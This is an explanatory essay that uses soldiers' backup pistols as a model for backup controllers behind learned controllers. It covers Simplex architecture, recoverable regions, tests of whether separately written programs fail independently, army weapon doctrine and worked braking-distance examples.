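# Fallback Weapons as a Model for Backup Controllers in AI Systems

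## The two arrangements being compared

A fallback is a second means of doing a job, held ready in case the first one fails. A soldier may carry a rifle as the primary weapon, for normal use, and a pistol as the fallback, for when the rifle jams, breaks or runs out of ammunition. Some cars, drones and aircraft have a similar arrangement. A neural network steers most of the time, and the fallback is a much simpler controller that can do one or two things, such as brake to a stop or level the wings.

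*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a small example in which a neural network drives a ground rover through a field of obstacles, and a baseline controller takes over when one of the network's commands could be unsafe. The design is named after the Simplex architecture, the standard way to hand control from an unverified controller to a simple, verified one. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, is a much larger example. It pairs an end-to-end learned driving system with a parallel "classical safety stack", according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*.

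The levelling kind of backup has already saved a life, though the primary was a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system included a monitor, the component that decides whether the primary may stay in control. A soldier has no separate monitor and has to notice that the rifle has stopped working.

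### Why nobody can check a learned controller completely

A controller is a program that takes readings from a machine many times a second, such as its speed, tilt and camera images, and sends commands to its motors, brakes or control surfaces. In a conventional controller, an engineer wrote the rule that turns the readings into commands. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile factory robot, where the rule compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses.

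A learned controller contains no such readable rule. Its behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusted until the network imitated recorded examples or scored well by trial and error. The number of parameters varies widely. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) replaces the conventional control loops in PX4, a drone autopilot, with a network that has to be small because the flight computer has limited memory. Alpamayo 1, a driving model that Nvidia released for researchers, has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

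Checking a program means comparing what it does with a specification of what it should do. A learned controller usually has no such specification, and training examples are used instead. Engineers use a network to recognize pedestrians because they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values.

There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. A grey picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 different forms. Testing a sample of situations is of limited help because the required failure rates are so low. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation tolerates the worst failures only if they are "extremely improbable", around one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to log that many hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical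 Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish such rates for any software, learned or not.

Conventional software has the testing problem too, but engineers can sometimes prove that a short program meets a clear specification. They mostly cannot do this for large neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of mathematical checking, called formal verification, still has severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to such models. Researchers have verified some neural controllers, though a network that reads a dozen numbers from a drone's motion sensors is far easier to verify than one that reads camera images.

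The last difficulty is the most awkward for a backup's designer. A network gives an answer even when an input is unlike anything in its training, and it can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues mention a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with no label for dogs, so the network cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. A pedestrian detector trained in summer may likewise fail on people in winter coats. A jammed rifle stops firing, but a network that has misread the road keeps sending commands at the usual rate, and its confidence score cannot by itself be relied on to reveal the error.

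### What a fallback is not

An identical spare is the simplest kind of backup, and it protects against damage that strikes one copy at random, such as a cracked part or a burnt-out chip. It doesn't protect against design faults, because both copies share them. Software has no physical parts to break, so nearly all of its faults are design faults, and a second copy of a network will make the same mistake when given the same picture.

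In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, all of them run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. Each program does the full job, whereas a fallback does a smaller one. A pair of programs can also be used to detect errors. In the Gothenburg area, the Swedish railways ran two signalling programs side by side and turned the lights red when the programs' outputs differed. The red light is a fallback in this sense, and the second program is part of the monitor.

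That difference in size is the main argument for fallbacks. A set of lecture slides after the computer scientist Lui Sha, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, uses power steering as its example. The safety requirement is that the driver never loses the steering, and the performance requirement is that the wheel turns easily. A mechanical linkage meets the first and ignores the second, and it can be much simpler as a result. The slides then assume that a component of complexity C, built with effort E, survives to time t with probability

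R = e^(−kCt/E)

where k is a constant. Complexity lowers reliability and effort raises it. Take a component that lasts ten years on average. The formula gives these chances that the system still works:

| Design | After 1 year | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One component alone | 0.905 | 0.223 |
| Three such components, majority vote | 0.975 | 0.127 |
| Three versions sharing one budget, majority vote | 0.833 | 0.0004 |
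| One component plus a backup a tenth as complex | 0.999 | 0.892 |
| The same pair, splitting one budget equally | 0.996 | 0.754 |

Voting does worse than a single component in the long run because two of its three components must still be working. The simple backup is much more reliable in the table, but the table depends on generous assumptions. Sha's formula is based on a belief that complexity causes bugs and was not fitted to failure records. "Works" means only that the safety requirement holds. Every row with more than one component also assumes that the components fail independently and that the voter or switch never fails, though a designer would mostly want to know whether those assumptions are true.

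The last mechanism similar to a fallback is the filter. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) sorts safety mechanisms into filtering, switching and latched. In that paper, a filter takes the primary's desired command, u_des, and sends on the closest command that keeps the system safe, u_act. If a network driving a car commands slightly too much speed in a bend, the filter lowers the commanded speed slightly and the network keeps steering. A switching mechanism runs a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control to the primary. A latched mechanism keeps control for longer, until a specified condition is met.

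Switching and latched mechanisms count as fallbacks here because they stop the primary's commands from having any effect. A soldier's change to the pistol is latched. The soldier has no equivalent of a filter, because a pistol cannot adjust a rifle's aim. An outside observer can't always tell a fallback from a filter. Kani describes the Mercedes as having redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, which fits a classical stack that takes over from the primary, vetoes its commands, or only adjusts them.

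### Three meanings of "independent"

Designers nearly always describe backups as independent, which can mean that different people built the primary and the backup, that different people checked them, or that the two fail on different occasions. Only the last kind of independence keeps people safe, and the first two do not guarantee it.

Even ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, puts two meanings of independence under one entry. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software firm's guide to the terms, defines independence as the absence of dependent failures between elements "or organizational separation of the parties performing an action". A manufacturer could meet the second part of this definition by reorganizing its staff, without changing the vehicle's design.

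The third claim has an exact form. Two parts fail independently if the failure of one leaves the chance of the other's failure unchanged:

P(fallback fails | primary fails) = P(fallback fails)

A fallback should be judged by how likely it is to work once the primary has failed, because nobody uses it while the primary is working. A pistol that fires perfectly on the range every month may still be a poor fallback if the mud that stopped the rifle is also in the holster.

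Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and did not discuss it with each other. Of the 27 programs, 23 got more than 99.9% of a million random tests right. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 tests on which two or more failed. There were actually 1,255 such tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

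Training at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both. Separate acceptance tests did not catch these faults either. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 cases, but one team wrote the generator for all the sets, so the checks were only weakly separate. One of the shared faults was a geometry error. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This error made one program fail 37 times, and each time another program failed too.

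*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI systems as the programmers. It combined five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. If those programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would be expected in a million tests, but there were 429. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and each failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Much of this came from one mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which for a flat triangle is far bigger than the smallest circle that covers them.

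Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because a majority vote passes along any mistake that two of the three members share.

Different people, or different models, make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are hard. Some of the 2026 failures did come from an ambiguity in the common specification. But Knight and Leveson used a specification already debugged in an earlier project, and they judged that none of their common faults came from unclear wording. The circle mistake was also an error in geometry rather than a result of unclear wording.

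These results apply less to a network with a brake controller behind it than they first appear to, because all 75 programs in the two experiments were trying to do the same job, while a fallback does a different and easier one. The experiments show that programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently, but they do not measure how often a learned controller and a simple one fail together.

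Aviation regulators make much the same distinction. The authorities of Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada set out a common position in 2025 in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. What they call process independence, which concerns how people organise development work, makes errors less likely but gives no protection against those that remain. For that protection they look to separately developed parts and to functions that differ in what they do, and they recommend making the alternate function simpler than the primary. They add that a manufacturer who calls a part simple has to prove it with tests and analyses that cover every foreseeable operating condition.

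An outside condition can still defeat both a primary and its fallback, even if their designs differ. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers call a single fault or condition that makes the primary and the fallback fail together a common cause. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) distinguishes common cause failures from cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes another's. Evaluating a fallback therefore requires knowing which of the primary's failures it would share, and a bare assurance that the two are independent does not provide that information.

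### When the comparison is useful

Comparing a pistol to a brake controller is useful only where reasoning from the pistol gives a correct design rule for the controller. A few similarities between the two don't prove that it will.

A soldier might reason that a second rifle of the same model would be poor insurance against a flaw in that model. By the same reasoning, a second copy of the network should not be the fallback, because both copies would misread the same dog.

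A fallback controller can keep a system safe only from within a certain set of states, called its recoverable region, so the switch has to happen while the system is still inside it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet and its brakes may be perfect, but it is going to hit the wall. A pistol, by contrast, works just as well a second after the rifle has jammed as a second before. A designer who followed the pistol model would let the network run until it had plainly failed before switching, which could be too late.

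## Why armies issue a second weapon and how soldiers change to it

The U.S. Army's *Rifle and Carbine* (2016), the training circular for the M4 and M16 rifles, presents drawing a pistol as one of several options for a soldier whose rifle stops firing. The soldier's priority is still to defeat the target, so the soldier should choose whichever option does that fastest.

### The choice after a stoppage

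The soldier first considers how far away the enemy is and what the enemy can do. If the pistol can defeat that threat, the soldier changes to it. If it can't, or if the soldier has no pistol, the soldier moves quickly to cover, tells the rest of the team, and clears the rifle. An enemy machine gun 200 metres away is beyond a pistol's range, so a soldier facing one should act as if they had no pistol.

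A note later in the same chapter gives a slightly different rule, under which the soldier calls out "stoppage", takes cover and clears the rifle, and draws the pistol first only if the threat is too close. The two rules lead to the same action when the enemy is in the same room or across a valley, but they can differ when the enemy is 20 metres away and there is a wall to hide behind. The pistol could probably deal with that enemy, so the soldier would draw it under the first rule, but would take cover under the note unless 20 metres counts as too close.

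Under the U.S. Army's *Pistol* (2017), the matching circular for the M9, soldiers change to the second weapon for targets less than 25 metres away. A distance is easier to remember in a fight than a judgement about what the pistol can defeat, but it doesn't reflect the wall or how well the soldier shoots.

The draw has five steps. The soldier grips the pistol, releases the holster's catch and pulls the pistol straight up, turns the muzzle towards the target, brings in the other hand, and pushes the pistol out to eye level. Then the soldier finds the target again and carries on shooting.

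These instructions appear to be current. The U.S. Army amended the rifle circular again in November 2019 but left the chapter on stoppages unchanged. American Rifleman's *Army Announces Type Classification Of New Infantry Rifle, Machine Gun* (2025) reported that the M7 was replacing the M4A1 carbine in close combat units, and the U.S. Army's *USAMU builds Soldier lethality during M7 fielding with 25th Infantry Division* (2026) describes soldiers in Hawaii learning to use it in January 2026. The new rifle may need different clearing drills, but the choice between drawing a pistol and taking cover depends on the enemy and the pistol, so the instructions for making it should still apply.

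### Clearing the rifle

The U.S. Army says the aim of all corrective action is "a properly functioning weapon". A soldier who draws the pistol still has to clear the rifle once the threat has gone.

The drill has two levels. If the rifle clicks but doesn't fire when the soldier pulls the trigger, the soldier taps the bottom of the magazine, pulls back and releases the charging handle (which works the bolt by hand), and tries to fire again. If the rifle clicks again, the soldier puts in a new magazine and repeats the drill.

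The second level is for stoppages that the tap and pull have twice failed to fix, and for a trigger that will not move or feels like "mush". The soldier looks into the rifle to see what kind of jam it is. In a double feed, for example, the rifle has started to load a second round behind one still in the chamber. To fix this, the soldier has to take out the magazine, clear the rifle, check that the chamber is empty, and load again from a fresh magazine.

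Soldiers choose a drill by the rifle's symptoms and do not stop to work out the cause. Under the circular's "look last" rule, the soldier keeps watching the enemy, tries the drill most likely to work, and inspects the rifle properly only when the danger is over. This is sensible because a soldier can choose between the rifle and the pistol without knowing why the rifle stopped. A monitor for a learned controller could follow the same rule. It must detect that the car is going to hit the wall, but it need not identify which part of the network misread the scene.

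A rare failure called a cook-off is an exception, because drawing a pistol doesn't solve it. If a soldier fires several magazines in a row without a pause, the chamber can become hot enough to set off a round by itself, and the rifle could still fire after the soldier switches weapons. The army considers this unlikely in a well-maintained rifle, and advises soldiers to keep the rifle pointed at the target or in a safe direction until the barrel cools.

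A misbehaving network is more like an overheated rifle that keeps firing than a jammed one, because it goes on sending commands. Its fallback therefore has to cut the network off as well as take over its job. A soldier with a jammed rifle only has to change weapons, because the rifle has already stopped firing.

### Who gets a pistol, and why

The British reasons for issuing pistols come closest to a pure fallback. In 2013 the defence ministry ordered more than 25,000 Glock 17 pistols to replace its old Brownings. SowetanLive reported that the Glocks were mostly for personal protection, either if the primary weapon failed or in close surroundings such as the compounds soldiers were searching in Afghanistan. Colonel Peter Warden, who headed the ministry's light weapons team, said that if your rifle fails at close quarters, "you need to have some other way of defending yourself".

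Warden also explained why this mattered more than it used to. Cold War soldiers prepared to fight at about 400 yards, while those in Iraq and Afghanistan met threats much closer. A pistol is no use at 400 yards, and a soldier at that distance has a better chance of clearing a jammed rifle before the enemy arrives. Even if rifles jammed just as often in both kinds of war, a pistol would have helped with far more of the jams in Iraq and Afghanistan.

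The purchase shows that the ministry still wanted its forces to have pistols, but it is weak evidence of how often soldiers need them because a rifle has failed. Britain was replacing a pistol it already had, the Browning. *New pistols for UK Armed Forces*, the government's announcement, explains that the Browning had become expensive to maintain after more than 40 years and that the contract was not a response to any specific threat.

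The US Army's 2017 decision is more revealing because the Army had to choose who would get a pistol for the first time. *Army Explains New Dual-Arming Policy for Modular Handgun System* (Cox, 2017) reported that squad leaders and team leaders would carry the new XM17 pistol along with their M4 carbines. *Army fields Modular Handgun System ahead of schedule* (Suits, 2017) described this as a requirement for team leaders and everyone above them. Junior leaders had not usually carried a pistol before, except in special operations and military police units.

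The army had considered giving both weapons to the whole infantry, and to engineers and scouts, but decided against it. The 75th Ranger Regiment does arm all its members with both, but officials said Rangers train differently from ordinary infantry battalions. A lieutenant in the 101st Airborne Division, the first unit to receive the new pistol, told reporters there was "no real need" for the basic rifleman to have one. The lieutenant thought team leaders could control their teams better with both weapons.

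Daryl Eastlick, an army weapons official, also wanted soldiers to have a weapon they could fire with one hand in a confined space or while the other hand was busy. A corporal mentioned crawling through tight spaces, where a pistol is handier than a rifle. Eastlick added that the army wanted a more "offensive" weapon than the M9, which is an odd requirement for emergency equipment.

Nobody in Cox's or Suits's account mentions a jammed rifle. The army's choice of who got pistols also suggests that jams were not its main concern. A team leader and a rifleman who carry the same carbine should have about the same number of stoppages, so a backup for stoppages would be about equally useful to both. Cost, weight and training time might still have led the army to issue pistols to only a few people. But it chose those people by their job, and a leader is more likely to have a hand occupied by a radio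 or map than to carry a less reliable rifle.

For riflemen without pistols, the rest of the team is the backup. When a rifleman shouts "stoppage" and runs for cover, the others know that they have one fewer rifle firing and can make up for it. This may be part of the reason the army could leave most of its infantry without a second weapon. A learned controller driving a car alone has no team to make up for its failure, so its designer has a stronger reason to include a fallback.

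Other armies also use pistols for more than one purpose. *Glock G17 Gen 4*, the New Zealand Defence Force's page on its service pistol, lists two uses: personal protection where a full-sized rifle is not appropriate, and backup for the primary weapon. Australian soldiers may carry a pistol on missions where a rifle would look too aggressive, or in the offices of a base where a supposed ally might attack them. The pistol is then their primary weapon, and they may have no rifle within reach.

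Soldiers also draw the pistol when the rifle's magazine is empty. The rifle still works, but the enemy may not allow time to reload it. The pistol has its own ammunition, so it can fire when the rifle has run out.

Because pistols have all these uses, an army could reasonably issue them even if its rifles never jammed. This makes the pistol a poor test of whether fallbacks are worth having. Most fallback controllers have no other use, so a controller that can only brake a car to a stop has to be justified by the crashes it prevents.

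### How much time a pistol saves

The best figures on speed come from training courses run by Australia's Special Air Service Regiment. With a suitable holster, its soldiers could bring a pistol into action about three seconds sooner, on average, than they could reload an F88, the standard Australian rifle. For an M4, the difference was about two seconds.

These are averages from special forces courses, and ordinary soldiers may do worse. They also compare drawing a pistol with reloading a rifle, and don't directly measure the time to clear a jam. Clearing a double feed takes longer than a reload because it includes one, so the pistol should save even more time there. The simple tap and pull leaves the magazine in place, and a practised soldier might finish it about as quickly as a draw. The pistol's advantage in that kind of stoppage is that it will probably fire, whereas the soldier doesn't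 know whether the tap has worked until they next pull the trigger.

Two or three seconds matter a great deal at short range. In an example from the U.S. Army's pistol circular, a soldier needs one second to draw, and an attacker 20 feet (about 6 metres) away can reach the soldier before the first shot. At the same speed, an attacker would cover about 12 metres in two seconds and 18 metres in three, a large part of the 25 metres within which the army wants soldiers to use the pistol. The seconds matter even more against an attacker with a gun, who does not need to cover any distance.

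The example also shows that a soldier may not have the second needed to draw the pistol, even though the rifle's jam does not affect it. The soldier therefore has something like a recoverable region, with an outer and an inner edge. The enemy must be within the pistol's range, but if the enemy is too close and already moving, the soldier cannot draw in time. Even then, drawing may still be better than trying to reload.

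A badly designed changeover can use up the time the fallback was supposed to save. Soldiers had to switch off the Browning's manual safety catch, while the Glock has only internal safeties and can stay loaded in its holster. According to SowetanLive, Warden thought this saved one or two seconds and said that someone in a panic should not "have to start thinking about too many steps". Warden also told the British Army's magazine, Soldier (2013), that the Glock was "easier to bring into action".

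If Warden's estimate is right, releasing a safety catch could take nearly as much time as a pistol saves over reloading an M4. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different armies and probably from different pistols. It is still a good reason to time the whole changeover, from the rifle's click to the pistol's first shot, instead of only judging how good the pistol is once it is in hand.

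### How far a pistol reaches

A pistol has much less range than a rifle. Soldiers with the M4 normally set their sights for 300 metres, and the US Army's rifle circular includes aiming corrections for up to 600. The NZDF gives 25 metres as the limit for its Glock, and US soldiers stop relying on the M9 at the same distance. That is about a twelfth of the distance for which soldiers normally set their rifle sights.

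Even 25 metres is optimistic for many soldiers. In a trial at the Special Air Service Regiment's barracks in Perth, 19 volunteers each had ten rounds to knock down six steel plates, about 15 centimetres across, from seven metres. Thirteen knocked down all six with the Browning, and 16 did with the most successful of the five pistols. Eight of the volunteers were novices, and each had only one attempt with each pistol, so trained soldiers should do better. On the other hand, the plates were stationary and the shooters were not under fire.

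Shooting with one hand makes this harder, because the second hand steadies the pistol and helps control its recoil. The U.S. Army describes the one-handed grip as one for extreme situations, such as an injury to the other hand. Yet one-handed use was among the main reasons for giving pistols to team leaders, since a soldier cannot easily fire a rifle with one hand.

Pistols can also jam, and the pistol circular has its own drills for clearing them. The quicker drill includes a firm tap on the magazine, as the rifle drill does. The drills do not include a third weapon, so a soldier whose rifle and pistol have both stopped can rely only on cover and the team.

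### What a designer could take from the doctrine

The army judges the pistol by whether it works against the enemy in front of the soldier, even if it is worse than the rifle and not good in general. The equivalent test for a brake controller is whether braking now, at this speed and on this road, will stop the car before it hits something, which a short average stopping distance does not guarantee.

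When the second weapon would not help, a soldier can still take cover, which gives protection without either weapon. A car can get similar protection by stopping safely at the roadside. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the F-16's automatic system had to act while there was still enough height to recover. If a machine has no equivalent of cover, its designer has to make sure that the fallback takes over while it can still work.

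Under the doctrine, the pistol also gives soldiers time to fix the rifle, which often takes only a few seconds. A car's computer cannot fix a fault in its neural network at the roadside. The network may work again once the car has left the low sun that caused a misreading, but the fault remains and may cause another the next time the sun is low. A designer who uses the pistol as a model needs to decide what will happen in the time the fallback provides. For example, a human driver might take over, or the car might stay parked until somebody collects it.

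The last feature of the doctrine, that the soldier decides whether to change weapons, is the hardest to copy. Soldiers can consider the type of stoppage, the distance, and their skill with a pistol. This works because the soldier is separate from the rifle, so a jammed bolt does not affect the soldier's eyesight or judgement.

A learned controller does much of the soldier's job in addition to the rifle's. The U.S. Army's rifle circular describes the soldier as the weapon's "fire control system, ballistic computer, stabilization system, and means of mobility". In a self-driving car, the network may both see the road and decide where to go, so when it fails, it can misread the road or make a bad decision. If the network also decides when to hand over control, it is like a soldier who has mistaken a civilian for an enemy and must decide whether to change weapons. The soldier would see no reason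 to change, and would aim the pistol at the same person after changing.

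## How a fallback controller takes over from a learned one

Engineers who use the Simplex architecture limit the learned controller's authority instead of trying to prove that the controller is safe. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the controller stays in charge only while the conditions for safe operation hold. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts a list.

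### Sorting with an unverified program

Suppose an engineer has two sorting programs. One is bubble sort, which is slow, but the engineer has proved it correct. The other is fast but too complicated to verify. The engineer wants the speed without ever getting a wrongly sorted list.

Sha's design runs a fast sorting program and a slow one, bubble sort, in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in the fast program cannot damage the slow one. The fast program can only reach the list through a small verified component, which lets it reorder items but not add, delete or change them. When the fast program finishes, the component goes through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong, or a timer expires before the fast program finishes, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

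The output is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that even a human could replace the fast program. The ban on changing items matters as much as the check, because without it a faulty program could return 1, 2, 3 for every request, which is in order but unrelated to the list it was given.

Driving is harder than sorting. A list is easy to check, and a badly sorted one does no harm until someone uses it. But there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one, and the car has already moved by the time anyone sees the result of a bad one. Sha therefore judges a command by the state it would lead to. The monitor lets even a poor command through if the fallback could still keep the system safe starting from that state.

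Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of control laws (the rules that turn the pilot's inputs and the sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces). The normal controller is complex and optimizes flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

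Neither of these controllers is learned, and the older one's reputation rests on long service, not on a proof. That service was on a different aircraft, so Boeing would still have needed evidence that the control laws suited the 777. But the example shows that a fallback can be a complete flight controller rather than an emergency brake.

### One cycle, step by step

A digital controller works in cycles. In the experiments below, a cycle lasts between 4 milliseconds, for a balancing pendulum, and 100 milliseconds, for a small rover. Each cycle of a Simplex system goes like this:

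1. The sensors measure the system's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next cycle.
4. If that state is inside the recoverable region, the system carries out the command.
5. If it is outside, the monitor discards the command and the fallback takes over.

This is safe because the monitor checks each command before the system executes it. If the system starts inside the recoverable region, every command the monitor accepts keeps it there. When the monitor rejects a command, the system is therefore still in that region, and the fallback can recover it.

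This argument holds whether the network chose a bad command because it misidentified a dog, met a situation missing from its training, or contained a programming error. In this sense, the fallback is independent of every fault in the network's choice of commands, which is a much stronger property than having different people write the two controllers.

The argument depends on three other conditions that Sha lists: faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly under all the faults the designer has planned for. The monitor also needs correct information about the state, which it may not have if it shares a faulty sensor with the network, and its prediction must be accurate.

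In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the separation that Sha asks for on a single chip. The network ran in one virtual machine, and the monitor and fallback ran in another. Only the second machine could drive the motors. In their pendulum system, the monitor also checked that fresh commands were arriving from the network, since a late command can be as bad as a wrong one. They tested the separation on a rover by letting a simulated attacker raise the network's top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The monitor still enforced its speed limits near the walls, and the rover finished its course.

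### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which a particular fallback can still keep the system safe. Better brakes enlarge it, for example, but it doesn't depend on how good the learned network is.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* gives the definition in symbols. Let s be the current state, a a command, and f(s, a) the state that follows. Let β(s) be the command that the fallback would give in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. The recoverable region R is the largest set for which

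R ∩ U = ∅, and if s ∈ R then f(s, β(s)) ∈ R

The first condition means that no state in R is unsafe. The second means that one step under the fallback always leads to another state in R, so any number of steps does too. The monitor has to switch whenever f(s, a) is outside R.

Engineers can rarely calculate the largest such set, so they look for a smaller one that they can prove. One way is to find a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that behaves like energy. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so if it starts with too little energy to reach the rim, it never gets out. For a fallback that steers the system towards a target state x = 0, the function V must satisfy

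V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and dV/dt < 0 while the fallback is in control

The region is the set of states x where V(x) ≤ c. The designer chooses c so that the conditions hold throughout the region and it contains no unsafe states.

Nesti and colleagues used this method for their pendulum, which a small network kept upright on a rotating arm. The state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. The function was V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a constant matrix, and the region was every state with V below 1. Calculating V took less than half a microsecond. When someone pushed the pendulum hard enough, V rose and the fallback took over and steadied it. The network regained control once V had fallen to 0.1.

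Their monitor checked only the current state. They skipped the prediction in step 3 because the computer had little time to spare and their estimate of the region was much smaller than the true one, though they acknowledged that a guarantee needs the prediction. The fallback never lost control of the pendulum in their tests. That is encouraging, but a single violent command could in principle have pushed the pendulum out of the true region within one cycle.

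The other method uses reachable sets. Software starts from a set of states S and works out every state the system could get to with the fallback in control, allowing for uncertainty. If we call the result Reach(S), then S is safe when

S ∩ U = ∅ and Reach(S) ⊆ S

No algorithm can calculate reachable sets exactly for every system, so the software overestimates them. This errs on the side of safety, but it makes the calculated recoverable region too small, so the monitor can take control from a network that is doing nothing dangerous.

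*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a region of states from which the fallback is proven to cope, then enlarges it during operation. The method was tested in simulations of a racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks, with a fallback that steers to the centre line, turns parallel to the road and stops. Whenever the main controller's action would have taken the car outside the region, the software tried to prove that the fallback could cope from there too. If the proof succeeded, the software added the new states to the region. The initial calculation took about 20 minutes, each later proof less than a second, and an ordinary check about 10 milliseconds.

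Trying to prove more at once did not help. With the smallest additions, the software enlarged the region 2,945 times in seven and a half laps, and the fallback took over 123 times. When the additions were four times as large, the software enlarged the region only 803 times, and the fallback took over 268 times because more of the proofs failed. The simulated car could also change speed instantly, so it had no braking distance, which largely determines the region for a real car.

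### A car approaching an obstacle

Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback can only brake, and it slows the car by 6 metres per second every second. The switch takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car keeps its speed. If v is the speed, τ the delay and a the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.2 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 4 + 33.3 = 37.3 metres

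The recoverable region is every combination of speed and gap where the gap exceeds d. The monitor must therefore act before the gap closes to 37.3 metres. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must act whenever a check finds a gap of 39.3 metres or less.

On a wet road the brakes may manage only 3 metres per second every second, and the distance rises to 70.7 metres. Speed matters even more, because the braking part of the distance grows with its square:

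| Speed | Distance needed, dry road | Distance needed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10.3 m | 18.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 37.3 m | 70.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 81.0 m | 156.0 m |

Suppose the monitor is set for a dry road but the road is wet. It switches at 37.3 metres, as designed, and the fallback brakes as hard as it can. The car still hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h. The network's mistake is survivable, and neither the monitor nor the fallback has a bug. They fail together because the designer used the same wrong figure for both.

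A cautious designer could assume that the road is always wet. On dry roads, the monitor would then take over almost twice as far from an obstacle as necessary, and the vehicle would brake for parked cars that the network was about to steer around. The designer could instead measure the road's grip and adjust the region to match, but safety would then depend on one more measurement.

The delay, during which the car travels 4 metres, is like the second a soldier needs to draw a pistol. In both cases, the danger gets closer during the switch.

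### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the primary controller stays off until a person turns it on again. This is simple and cautious, but one bad command can end the whole trip. Neural Simplex returns control automatically and retrains the network while the fallback is in charge. During that time the network still proposes commands, but they are not carried out. A simulation predicts their effects, and the training procedure penalizes those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

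In one rover experiment, the fallback controller brakes the rover to a stop, turns it to a safe heading and drives it slowly forward. The rover needs 0.2 metres to brake from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, and the design adds a margin of 0.21 metres. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback if a command would bring a rover at full speed within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. To keep control from switching back and forth, it returns control to the learned controller only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

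The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the fallback stepped in on 456 of those runs. In a separate test from 1,000 positions, the original network attempted an unrecoverable command on 100 runs and the retrained one on 8. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so part of the improvement may come from the network learning that layout.

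Retraining changes the primary controller, so earlier tests were run on a different network from the one now in use. The safety argument still holds because it never relied on the network, but any evidence about how often the fallback will have to act goes out of date.

The same work also reports a problem with how some networks were trained. On a simulated pendulum, a guard replaced each unrecoverable command from these networks with the fallback's command, and only the replacement was used as a training example. These networks later produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for the bad command produced none. A network trained without consequences for its mistakes may never learn to avoid them, and will then need its fallback constantly.

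Neural Simplex lets some information pass from the safe side to the network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this cooperation to perception to make better use of both sides. A fault could travel along each such link, so a designer who adds one has to show again that the two sides can fail separately.

### Using a fallback that nobody has verified

A designer might want to use a good controller as the fallback even if it is too complicated to verify. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues show how to do this by checking the fallback's plan instead of the fallback itself.

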